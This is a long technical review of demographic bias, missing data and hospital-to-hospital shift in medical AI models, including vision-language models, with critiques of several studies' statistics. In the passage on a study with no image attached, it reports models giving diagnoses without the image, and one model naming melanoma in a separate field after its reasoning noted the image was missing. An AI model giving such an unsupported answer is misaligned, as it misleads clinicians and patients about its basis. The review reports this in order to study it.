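*Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* (Mehda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) traces how bias enters at each stage. If radiologists overlook disease more often in one group, the model learns from reports that contain those errors. The matching step can add errors because training pushes each X-ray away from other patients' reports, even when two of the 100 patients have the same pneumonia. The image encoder can pick up demographic information, as the previous sections described. Finally, the prompt can introduce bias if it names the patient's race or if its solved cases all come from one group.

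Further training may not close the gaps between groups. Mehda and colleagues cite an audit of four CLIP-style X-ray models in which every form of further training raised accuracy, but the gaps stayed the same or grew. They treat this as only a strong hypothesis because the audit covered so few models.

### Chest X-rays: larger gaps than radiologists

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, by Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed test of how zero-shot classification differs between groups. They studied CheXzero, a CLIP-style model trained on the Boston X-rays and reports. They tested it on about 859,000 X-rays from Boston, Stanford, the NIH, Spain and Vietnam. Only the Boston and Stanford data listed race.

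In the Boston data, CheXzero gave a false "no finding" more often to women, to patients aged 18–40 and to Black patients, and even more often to Black women. Among women, the rate was about 20 percentage points higher at ages 18–40 than over 80. Groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, as in the image-only study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, so a shift in scores between groups probably explains part of the gap. The published group sizes match the whole Boston dataset, which suggests that the test included X-rays the model was trained on. But the same pattern appeared in the Stanford, NIH and Vietnamese data.

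Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 Stanford X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.92 for an enlarged central chest outline, 0.94 for fluid around the lungs and 0.92 for lung opacity, and its overall accuracy was similar to or better than the radiologists'. But for all three findings, rates of missed disease differed more between patient groups with CheXzero than with the radiologists.

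The size of that difference is much less certain than the published p-values imply. Some are as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, probably because the test counted 1,000 random redraws of the same X-rays as new data. If the 666 X-rays had the same mix of patients as the full Stanford dataset, only about 36 came from Black patients and about 15 from Black women, and not all of them had the disease being tested for. The comparison with radiologists is therefore least reliable for the group with the most striking result.

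The Spanish data included 48 tested findings that the model could detect reasonably well. The share of cases it missed differed between women and men by over 5 percentage points for 31 of these findings, and between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80 by over 20 points for 45. The age gap reached 100 points for breathing tubes in the neck, but the dataset's age mix implies that only about 14 X-rays showing these tubes came from the younger group.

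Learning from reports instead of labels did not reliably make CheXzero fairer. A conventional network trained on labels had an AUROC of 0.84 for "no finding" in the Boston test data, compared with 0.85 for CheXzero. CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups there, but the conventional network generally had smaller gaps in the other four datasets. Naming the group in the description, as in "The female patient has pneumonia", narrowed the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

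### FairCLIP and the glaucoma dataset

Harvard-FairVLMed, the first dataset built to test fairness in medical vision–language models, contains 10,000 images of the back of the eye with clinical notes. It also lists each patient's race, gender, ethnicity and language. The task is to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

Its creators used it in 2024 to develop FairCLIP, which adds a penalty to the usual image–text training. The penalty grows with the distance between the distribution of features in a whole training batch and that in each demographic group (*FairEnc*, 2026). Minimising it makes the model's features more similar across groups.

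If glaucoma is more common in one group, making the distributions match can remove useful information, as it can with demographic parity. The method also needs demographic labels, and the results depend on its settings. A successor, Robust FairCLIP, gives less weight to badly matched images and notes, but Mehda and colleagues point out that it handles only one characteristic, such as race or sex, in each training run.

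### Choosing fairer examples for the prompt

FairCLIP requires training, which a hospital usually cannot do with a commercial chatbot. In *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead changed the solved cases in the prompt. They tested the vision–language models Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-Med and LLaVA-v1.6 on the glaucoma dataset and on Stanford chest X-rays.

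The FADS method first sorts the labelled cases into 64 clusters of similar patients. It keeps the clusters most evenly split between two demographic groups and between patients with and without the disease. For each new patient, it then picks the two most similar cases from each of the four combinations of group and diagnosis, such as women with glaucoma and men without it. This gives eight relevant examples, balanced by group and diagnosis.

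The table shows Qwen's results on glaucoma. Each gap is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Gender gap | Race gap | Ethnicity gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 5.14 | 11.33 | 13.18 | 9.88 |
| Eight at random | 65.0% | 4.14 | 5.56 | 8.53 | 6.08 |
| Eight most similar | 65.3% | 3.21 | 4.15 | 15.03 | 7.46 |
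| From eight random clusters | 64.7% | 1.81 | 3.63 | 12.70 | 6.05 |
| FADS | 66.4% | 3.73 | 7.09 | 6.42 | 5.75 |

FADS cut the average gap by 4.13 points and randomly chosen examples cut it by 3.80, so nearly all of the benefit came from having examples at all. FADS left a larger race gap than any other way of choosing examples. Its main advantage was a smaller ethnicity gap, but that may be due to chance. The make-up of the random examples implies that the smallest ethnic group was at most 7% of the data, or about 70 of the 1,000 test patients, and accuracy in a group that size is uncertain by about 11 points in either direction.

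The paper's tables also conflict. One lists an accuracy of 65.3% and a race gap of 4.15 points for FADS, but the main table lists the same figures for the most similar examples. Until someone repeats the experiment, the results support adding examples to the prompt more than they support balancing them.

### Recent models: written reports and skin images

Free-text answers are harder to compare across groups because they can't simply be counted as right or wrong. Researchers usually score a generated report by its similarity to the radiologist's. *FairLLaVA* (2026) shows that several models, including MedGemma and Qwen2.5-7B, had small gaps in these scores between groups on the Boston X-rays largely because their reports were poor for everyone, so the gap alone is not enough to judge a model.

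A lack of significant differences can mislead too. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) compares the quality of a newer model's reports across sex, age and race, and finds no significant difference in any of 12 comparisons. But the average score was 1.13 for White women and 0.92 for non-White women, a difference that would matter if it were real.

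Skin images provide a more direct test because pathologists have confirmed the diagnoses. In *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.2 images of 460 skin lesions, 92 from each of five skin-tone groups. They found no significant differences between groups and concluded that the model performed consistently, but their own figures contradict this. The following results are from when the model judged whether a lesion was malignant from a magnified image alone.

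| Skin tone | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Darkest | 79% | 52% |
| Second darkest | 83% | 48% |
| Middle | 40% | 68% |
| Second lightest | 38% | 45% |
| Lightest | 48% | 64% |

The model detected 70 of 86 cancers (81%) in the two groups with the darkest skin and 60 of 144 (42%) in the other three. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the three lighter groups combined, the model did no better than guessing. The researchers tested the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and can hide a gap in sensitivity. Skin tone itself may not have caused the difference in detection, since the groups may have had different kinds of cancer.

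Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, found a gap in the opposite direction with a different model. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 656 photographs of skin lesions with biopsy results. Gemini was less accurate on cancers in the darkest skin than in lighter skin when the prompt had no skin-type label. The two studies used different images and measures, so they can't show which model is fairer, but they show that one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

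Bhagwat and colleagues then added a sentence stating the patient's skin type, sometimes deliberately giving the wrong one. Stating the correct skin type did not improve accuracy. When the sentence described very dark skin as very light, or the reverse, ChatGPT left the correct cancer out of its top three diagnoses more often. The published statistics imply that, of 97 cancers, ten dropped out of the top three and two entered it. Gemini showed no such effect.

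### Changing only a demographic word

The skin-type experiment is a form of word-swap test, in which a researcher submits the same case several times, changing only a word such as "Black" or "White", and compares the answers. Because the image and history stay the same, any consistent difference must come from the word. In one example from *MedQA-MM* (2026), adding a patient's race or ethnicity changed GPT-5.4-mini's diagnosis of a woman with breathlessness and a dry cough, even though the model also had her scans. The paper selected striking cases, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

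A word-swap test measures whether a model's answer changes with a word such as "Black", not whether the model is equally accurate across groups. A model could ignore the word and still read Black patients' X-rays less accurately. An answer that changes with the word is also not always wrong, because some diseases are more common in some groups.

Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, gave 705 dental X-rays to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same invented patient history each time. The prompt named one of five racial or ethnic groups and one of two sexes, or left both out.

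The effects were small and differed by model. On a five-point scale of how invasive the treatment should be, Gemini's recommendations were 0.026 points higher for Black than for White patients, and GPT-5.4's were 0.052 points higher for Hispanic patients. Claude's prognoses were 0.055 points worse for Black patients and 0.029 points better for Asian patients. The largest shift is the same as moving one patient in 18 by one point.

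Adding sex and race fields that read "Not stated" to the prompt changed GPT-5.4's stated confidence for 369 of the 705 images. A word-swap test therefore needs a control prompt with the same layout.

The diagnoses varied far more between models than with the patient's race. When given no demographic details, Gemini and GPT-5.4 gave an impacted tooth as the main diagnosis in about 85% of cases, and Claude did so in 3%. Saravi and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but dental experts had marked an impacted tooth in only 36% of the images. So in nearly half of the images, Gemini and GPT-5.4 must have diagnosed an impacted tooth that the experts had not marked.

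In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published quiz cases, giving the models either the images or a written description of them. With images, GPT-5 was right about half the time and the other two about a quarter of the time.

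The researchers report 14 significant differences by race or sex and conclude that the models are biased. But they made 288 comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 14 significant differences. They also suggest that asking the models to reason step by step may reduce bias, because none of the 14 differences occurred with that prompt. This is weak evidence, because many of the comparisons reuse the same answers, so chance findings tend to cluster.

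### A diagnosis with no image

A demographic description can have a much larger effect when the image is missing, for example because hospital software failed to attach it. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that a message contained an image, but attached none and asked for a diagnosis.

When the message came from a 32-year-old Black man or woman and mentioned a chest X-ray, GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of responses. For a white man of the same age, its most common diagnosis was a collapsed lung (54%). Claude usually declined to answer, but it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses to a 65-year-old white man who asked about a "skin mole". When Vohra replaced "mole" with "lesion", Claude declined every time. Gemini almost always declined to answer.

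These answers partly match real disease rates, since sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans and melanoma in older white people. But they are not based on an image, and a user might not notice. In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude noted in its written reasoning that the image was missing but still named a disease in the separate diagnosis field. Software that reads only that field would record a diagnosis based on the patient's description.

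### Teams of models, tested on text alone

Some developers have several copies of a language model discuss a case before giving a joint answer, hoping that individual errors will cancel out. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether this also removes bias. They used only text, so their results show how wording can affect the models' answers but not how models read images.

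Researchers changed the patient's race in 120 real emergency cases and gave the cases to teams of AI models. Each team had five copies of the same model (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 or Llama). The copies rated urgency on a five-level scale, discussed the case for two rounds and produced a joint rating.

Before any discussion, swapping the patient's race between Black and White changed the urgency rating in 6–11% of answers. Some ratings would have changed anyway because the models' answers are partly random, but the changes mostly went one way. With Llama, the Black version received the more urgent rating 99 times and the White version 11 times.

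Wang and colleagues tried four arrangements for which copies of a model could read each other's answers, and none removed the difference. In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the joint rating was more urgent on average for Black patients. The gap was between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level, equivalent to moving two to seven patients in every 100 up by one level. Individual ratings differed from the urgency recorded at the hospital by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, so the models' general inaccuracy was a much larger problem than this gap.

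The models' explanations would not have revealed the gap. In a further test, Wang and colleagues collected 1,983 explanations from cases where the joint rating changed with race, and none mentioned race. Conversely, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that an explanation may add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or reliability even when the diagnosis stays the same.

Several attempts to reduce the gap failed. At the final step, telling the model to be fair or deleting race from the text changed the gap by at most about 0.02, because the copies' earlier ratings already reflected race. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

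Giving each of the five copies a different demographic version of the patient worked better. The difference between copies shown the Black version and those shown the White version shrank by 67–94% when every copy could read all the others' answers, but it remained or grew when each copy could read only the previous copy's answer.

A simpler remedy was to leave race and sex out of the text. Those words then cannot affect the model's output, and removing them barely changed accuracy. However, a model that also receives an image could still pick up demographic information from it.

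## What happens when some patients lack one of the data types?

Most of the experiments described so far used patients who had every data type the model needed. In practice, many patients never had the scan, couldn't afford the genetic test or have records at several hospitals. Even if a model treats patients with the same data alike, it can miss more disease in a group that more often lacks the most useful test.

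### A gap caused only by access

Suppose a cancer model has a sensitivity of 90% when it receives a genetic test result and 75% when it doesn't, whatever the patient's group. Among patients with cancer, 80% of group A have had the test, but only 40% of group B.

sensitivity in A = 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 75% = 87%

sensitivity in B = 0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 75% = 81%

The gap of 6 percentage points is the difference in access (40 points) multiplied by the gain from the test (15 points). A more informative test would therefore widen the gap unless access also became more equal. The test leaves nobody worse off, but group A gains 12 points from it and group B only 6.

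A researcher who studied only patients who had the genetic test would find 90% sensitivity in both groups and report no gap. The review *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* warns that test sets with complete data overstate accuracy in routine care, and that a model that needs complete data excludes many patients in poorer settings. If the model in the example needed the genetic test to run, it would find 72% of all cancers in group A and 36% in group B.

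Actual differences in access can be smaller than in the example. *Equity and Opportunities in Lung Cancer Care* cites an analysis of 28,511 American lung cancer patients, in which 40.4% of White patients and 27.9% of Black patients had molecular testing. With the example's sensitivities, that difference would produce a gap of about 2 points.

### Why some groups have fewer tests

Distance and cost are the most obvious reasons why some patients lack a data type. In *Geographic variability in contemporary utilization of PET imaging for prostate cancer*, Korn, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied 495,865 men newly diagnosed with prostate cancer who had Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. PET scans, which can show where a cancer has spread, were slightly more common in metropolitan counties (8.4% of patients) than in rural ones (7.2%). After adjustment for age,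 other illnesses and similar factors, the rural rate was 7.4% for White men and 5.0% for Black men. Rates varied far more between regions, from 2.2% to 20.8%.

Income and insurance also affect which patients lack data. *Trends and Disparities in the Use of Next-Generation Sequencing* (Hage Chehade, Ozay et al., 2026) examined tumour sequencing in 63,294 Americans with advanced cancer. Among lung cancer patients, the time to testing was 1.4 times as long for Black patients as for White patients, and 1.6 times as long in the poorest areas as in the richest. Testing also took 2.3 times as long at academic centres as at community clinics, so the pattern of missing tests may differ when a model developed at a university hospital is used elsewhere. The pattern also changes quickly. Of the lung cancer patients diagnosed in 2018, 42% were tested within a year, compared with 75% of those diagnosed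 in 2022.

Medical guidelines can also lead doctors to test some groups less. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of heart failure, which more often causes chest pain in men and fatigue in women. Guidelines based mainly on men may not prompt a doctor to order a heart scan for a woman with fatigue.

Doctors' expectations about individual patients are another possible cause. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* found that, among patients sent home from emergency departments, Black patients were less likely than White patients to have had the tests associated with their diagnosis. It found no such difference among patients admitted to hospital.

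Differences in how often patients' data are missing can affect a model's accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes an asthma model whose error rate was 1.35 times as high in the poorest quarter of children as in better-off children. Relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorest children and 24% of the others, which probably explains part of the gap in error rates.

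### When a missing test predicts the outcome

Sicker patients usually have more data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Those with severe, life-threatening illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients.

In *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness*, Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025) found a similar pattern among 20,000 adults discharged alive from a Boston hospital. Only 1,293 had all four data types: structured records, a chest X-ray, a radiology report and a discharge summary. Of these, 20.7% returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 13.3% of the rest.

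A missing test can be a useful clue, as with the D-dimer test in RadFusion, but it can mean different things in different groups. Suppose doctors skip a scan in group A only when the patient looks well, and 5% of unscanned patients are ill. In group B, many patients live far from a scanner, and 15% of unscanned patients are ill. A model that knows only that the scan is missing gives both groups the same risk. If most of its training patients came from group A, that risk will be close to 5%, well below the 15% in group B.

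Missing tests can also introduce errors into the diagnoses a model learns from. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang and Sjoding, 2022) points out that developers often label untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group less than others, a larger share of its ill patients will be labelled healthy. The data used to evaluate the model will usually contain the same errors, so the model's sensitivity in that group will look better than it is.

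### The usual remedies

The simplest remedy is to replace a missing value with an average. A more careful method, multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), predicts each missing value from the patient's other values and repeats the cycle several times. It produces several completed datasets to reflect uncertainty about the true values. When a whole scan is missing, a neural network can use the rest of the record to estimate the features it would have extracted from the image.

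Jeanselme and colleagues proved that filling in missing values with a separate average for each group can be less accurate, for the group it is meant to help, than using one average for everyone. Suppose doctors weigh only the thin patients in group B, who average 55 kg, while the group's unweighed patients average 75 kg. If the average of all recorded weights in both groups is 70 kg, filling in that figure is 5 kg too low on average for the unweighed patients, while filling in group B's recorded average is 20 kg too low. Nobody can tell from the recorded weights alone which method is more accurate, because that depends on the missing weights.

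A second remedy is masking, also called modality dropout. During training, the developer hides a data type from randomly chosen patients, and the model predicts the outcome from what remains. This prepares the model for incomplete data but can't replace the lost information. In *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026), the AUROC of a model trained this way still fell from 0.862 with complete data to an average of 0.775 with incomplete data, and from 0.718 to 0.667 on a second dataset. Random masking also gives the model no information about why a test is missing. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) cites the argument that models should train on the pattern of missing data they will meet in use.

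Developers can build fallback models, each for a different combination of data types. Late fusion makes this easy, because the system can average the predictions of whichever single-modality models have data. With early or joint fusion, four data types would require up to 15 models, and some combinations are too rare to train or test on. In *REMIND* (2026), a model scored a perfect 1.000 for one combination, but the test set included only about five patients with that combination.

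The last common approach treats the absence of a data type as information. The basic version adds a yes-or-no input for each data type, recording whether the patient has it. Liang and colleagues built a model that uses the pattern of available data to set the weight of each data type. After training, they calculated the average error for each pattern in a separate set of patients and used it to correct later predictions. For example, if patients without an X-ray returned to hospital 3 percentage points more often than predicted, the correction would add 3 points to the predicted risk of every patient without one.

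For predicting return to hospital, the AUROC was 0.706 with a basic model, 0.735 with weights that depended on the pattern of missing data, and 0.773 with the full method. The best of 13 competing methods reached 0.741. However, the correction is the same for all patients with the same pattern, whether they didn't need an X-ray or couldn't get one. The main results are also not broken down by demographic group.

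Developers can also give more weight in training to patients who had a test despite being unlikely to get one, as *Hybrid Federated Learning for Multimodal Fusion under Missing Modalities and Site Heterogeneity* (2026) does. In the genetic test example, each tested patient in group B would count as 1/0.40 = 2.5 patients. This weighting makes the training data more representative, but it doesn't help the model with a new patient who has no test.

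### The Multimodal Paradox

*The Multimodal Paradox* (Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues, 2025) tested adding and removing data types in two sets of emergency department records. In the first, MIMIC-Eye, the model predicted whether a patient would be admitted to hospital or sent home. It had seven inputs: arrival details, the triage assessment, vital signs, the patient's usual medicines, medicines dispensed during the visit, diagnosis codes and a chest X-ray. In the second, MIMIC-IV-Ext-MDS-ED, the model predicted admission to intensive care within 24 hours from an electrocardiogram (ECG), vital signs and recorded events.

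The researchers first turned everything into text. One vision–language model wrote a report on each X-ray and another described each ECG. A medical text encoder then converted all the text into numbers, and another network combined them. To assess fairness, they calculated the share of patients flagged (which demographic parity compares) and the sensitivity for each racial group and each gender.

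The researchers began with the X-ray or the ECG and added the other inputs one at a time. Accuracy rose in both datasets. In MIMIC-Eye, the model flagged fewer patients as inputs were added, and the difference between White and non-White patients grew. Sensitivity first fell, then recovered when the model received diagnosis codes and arrival details. In the intensive care dataset, the share of patients flagged and the sensitivity both rose, which they describe as an improvement in fairness.

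They then hid each input from the trained models at random, with the same probability for every patient. Accuracy, the share of patients flagged and sensitivity all fell, even when only a small proportion of the inputs was missing.

The racial difference in MIMIC-Eye grew partly because the model using X-rays alone performed close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.513, and flagged almost everyone. A model that flags everyone is useless, but it has no racial gap in sensitivity or in the share of patients flagged. Any added input that helped it tell patients apart would lower the share flagged and could open a gap.

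The improvement in the intensive care dataset is also doubtful, because rates can rise in both groups without moving closer together, as the results for single inputs show.

| Input used alone | AUROC | Sensitivity, White | Sensitivity, non-White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | 0.618 | 10.3% | 8.1% | 2.2 |
| Recorded events | 0.614 | 16.5% | 16.1% | 0.4 |
| Vital signs | 0.799 | 69.4% | 56.5% | 12.9 |

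Sensitivity is much higher with vital signs than with the ECG for both White and non-White patients, but the gap between the two groups is also about six times as large. The paper calls the disparities minimal, although a model using vital signs would miss 44% of non-White patients who needed intensive care, compared with 31% of White patients who did. The paper shows the trends for the combined models only as graphs, so it is hard to tell how large the gaps were.

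The masking test has a similar problem, since both groups' rates can fall without any loss of fairness. Random masking can show whether one group depends more on a particular input, but because it removes data equally from both groups, it can't show what happens when one group has less access to a test. In the genetic test example, it would be like giving both groups the same testing rate, which would remove the gap.

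### Tests with more realistic missing data

Random removal is still common in newer work, such as *GLR-MM* (2026), and it can make a model look more robust than it is. *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared random with non-random removal in intensive care data. The model kept an AUROC of about 0.85 with up to 50% of the data missing at random, but only up to 30% when the data were not missing at random. The study did not compare demographic groups.

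Which test is missing can matter more than how much data is missing overall. In *Loud or Silent?*, Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) trained a model that uses a heart ultrasound and an ECG to estimate ejection fraction, the measure that separates the two types of heart failure. They then removed one input at a time from the 245 test cases.

| Data available | Average error in percentage points | AUROC for ejection fraction of 40% or less |
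|---|---|---|
| Both | 10.3 | 0.766 |
| Ultrasound only | 15.1 | 0.750 |
| ECG only | 18.6 | 0.693 |

Poorer hospitals are also less likely to have the ultrasound. Bui and colleagues distinguish "loud" errors, where the estimate is close to the 40% threshold and may prompt a second look, from "silent" ones, where it is far from the threshold. If a patient's true ejection fraction is 35%, an estimate of 42% is a loud error and an estimate of 60% is a silent one. In simulated data, about 31% of the wrong classifications caused by losing the ultrasound were silent. The researchers plan to compare patients by sex, age and race but have not yet reported those results.

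Jeanselme and colleagues compared patient groups, but they studied missing laboratory values rather than whole missing data types. They predicted short-term survival in 36,296 intensive care patients from 67 laboratory tests, with many results missing. The AUROC was 0.745 when they filled gaps with the overall average, 0.736 with chained equations and 0.785 when they also gave the model indicators of which values were missing.

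The most accurate method was not always the fairest. When Jeanselme and colleagues filled in missing values using chained equations that included group membership, telling the model which values had been missing widened the AUROC gaps by sex and by insurance. With priority care for 30% of patients, filling in missing values with the overall average led the model to miss a smaller share of high-risk Black patients than of other high-risk patients. Using separate averages for Black and non-Black patients reversed this, although the overall AUROC was almost the same (0.744). No method was best for every group, so the researchers recommend trying several and comparing the results by group before choosing one.

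## Why does accuracy change at a new hospital, and do extra data types help?

Hospitals differ in their patients, scanners, laboratories and recording habits, as well as in which tests their patients lack, so a model used at a new hospital receives different data. A second data type gives the model more evidence about each patient, but it is also another input that can change between hospitals.

### Selection shift and measurement shift

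Selection shift (different patients) and measurement shift (different recording) can both affect any data type.

| Data | Selection shift | Measurement shift |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | One hospital mostly X-rays inpatients, another outpatients | Scanners and image processing differ |
| Health records | A memory clinic's patients are older than its healthy volunteers | One hospital records heart rate every few minutes, another every few hours |
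| Genomic assays | One centre sequences only advanced cancers | Laboratories use different methods or read different variants |

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, write the two shifts as separate parts of one formula. In simplified form, the data at any hospital follow

p(disease, background) × p(body | disease, background) × p(data | body)

The first term, selection, covers how common the disease is among the hospital's patients and how strongly it is associated with background factors such as age. The middle term describes how disease and age affect the body, and Zhu and colleagues assume that these effects are the same everywhere. The last term, measurement, includes the rules for assigning a diagnosis.

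The two shifts need different remedies. Converting images to a common format may correct for a new scanner, but not for an older set of patients. Either shift can lower accuracy, so a drop alone doesn't show which one caused it. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes measuring performance separately in patients at the new hospital who resemble those used to develop the model. If the model works well for them, the change in patient mix probably explains the drop. If it fails for them too, a difference in measurement is the more likely cause.

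### The X-ray model that learned the hospital

The best-known example of a model failing to transfer involves only images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

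A network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals combined and 0.815 in Indiana. Even without the Indiana test, the 0.931 should have raised suspicion, because the same network scored lower within each hospital separately: 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients.

The mixed test set was easier because the hospital was a strong clue to the diagnosis. Based on the published rates, about 92% of its X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, therefore gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule and got 0.861.

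A network can easily identify which hospital an X-ray came from. One trained to do this misidentified only 14 of 30,450 X-rays from the two hospitals. Technicians place a metal marker in the corner of the image to show left and right, and the markers differ between hospitals. But most parts of an NIH image were enough to identify its source without the marker. The stains on cancer slides also show which hospital the slides came from.

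Both kinds of shift contributed to the gap in pneumonia rates. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The Mount Sinai labels were also more liberal, because the labelling software counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

Zech and colleagues isolated the effect of each hospital's pneumonia rate by building five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

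| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at those hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on X-rays from those hospitals. The more the rates differed, the higher it scored on the mixed test set, although it had become no better at detecting pneumonia. Its performance in Indiana seemed to fall, but this finding is less certain because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia and each AUROC could be off by about 0.09.

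The problem remains even when a model is developed for a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%).

### When two data types share a shortcut

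A second data type can expose a shortcut like this only if it doesn't contain the same shortcut. A blood test could do so here, because the metal marker appears only in the image. Zhu and colleagues give Alzheimer's disease as an example of two data types sharing a shortcut. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, shrinks with age even in healthy people, and memory scores also fall with age. If a study enrols older people with Alzheimer's and younger people without it, both the MRI scan and the memory test can lead a model to treat signs of age as signs of disease.

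They also give a version with exact numbers. Let S be +1 for patients with a disease and −1 for the rest, with half in each group. Let B be a background factor, such as age, that is +1 for old patients and −1 for young ones. The two are unrelated in the population, but enrolment links them. B matches S in 90% of patients in the source data, which the model learns from, but in only 10% in the target data from the new hospital. The rule "old means ill, young means well" is therefore wrong for 10% of source patients and 90% of target patients, even though age and disease affect the body in the same way in both places.

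Now add a measurement of the body that depends on both:

D = S + B + noise

The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. D averages 0 for both young patients with the disease and old patients without it, so D alone can't separate them. Subtracting B leaves S plus noise. A rule that diagnoses disease when D − B is positive makes a mistake only when the noise exceeds 1, or two standard deviations, in the wrong direction. Its error rate is 2.3% in both the source and target data. The rule still uses age, but to interpret the measurement and not as evidence of disease.

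We can extend this to two data types. Suppose an MRI measure and a memory measure (scored so that higher means worse) each equal S + 2B plus independent noise, so age affects both twice as much as the disease does. These are the error rates of four rules.

| Rule | Source patients | Target patients |
|---|---|---|
| MRI alone | 9.8% | 88% |
| Average of MRI and memory | 10.0% | 90% |
| MRI alone, relative to age | 2.3% | 2.3% |
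| Average of both, relative to age | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In a healthy old patient, each measure averages −1 + 2 = +1, which looks like disease. Each is wrong about such patients 98% of the time, and both are wrong in 95% of them. Both mainly measure age, so agreement between the scan and the memory test doesn't confirm disease, though a doctor might think it does. Averaging the two reduces their separate noise but not the age effect they share, so the fused rule is slightly worse than MRI alone. Once both measures are adjusted for age, the same averaging cuts the error rate to about a tenth.

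### DISCERN between intensive care databases

In real data, nobody tells the developer which factor enrolment has distorted. Zhu and colleagues' method, DISCERN, tries to find it by comparing at least three source datasets. It estimates each patient's hidden disease state and looks for whatever differs between datasets among patients in the same state. Calling that U, it scores the evidence for disease as

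evidence = log [p(all data | ill) / p(all data | well)] − log [p(U | ill) / p(U | well)]

The first term is the usual evidence, and the second removes the part that enrolment could have created.

In simulations where the target reversed the source pattern, a model without the correction ranked patients almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.043 for the disease state. With the correction, the AUROC was 0.883. However, the correction lowers performance when the shortcut still holds. In a target where the link was even stronger than in the source, the AUROC was 0.995 without the correction and 0.880 with it.

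Those simulations supplied the true underlying variables, which no hospital has. When the model had to infer them from raw data, its AUROC under reversal fell to 0.118, far worse than guessing. The mathematical solution therefore depends on variables that the software cannot yet work out by itself.

In the main clinical test, Zhu and colleagues trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They trained models on one of two American databases, MIMIC-IV or eICU, and tested them on the other, then repeated the test with the databases swapped. MIMIC-IV comes from a single hospital, while the eICU test patients came from 57 hospitals.

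| Method | AUROC, eICU to MIMIC-IV | AUROC, MIMIC-IV to eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, ordinary training | 0.782 | 0.777 |
| DISCERN | 0.818 | 0.812 |
| Early fusion, simpler network | 0.808 | 0.783 |
| Late fusion, simpler network | 0.793 | 0.792 |
| Simpler network with averaged weights | 0.820 | 0.790 |

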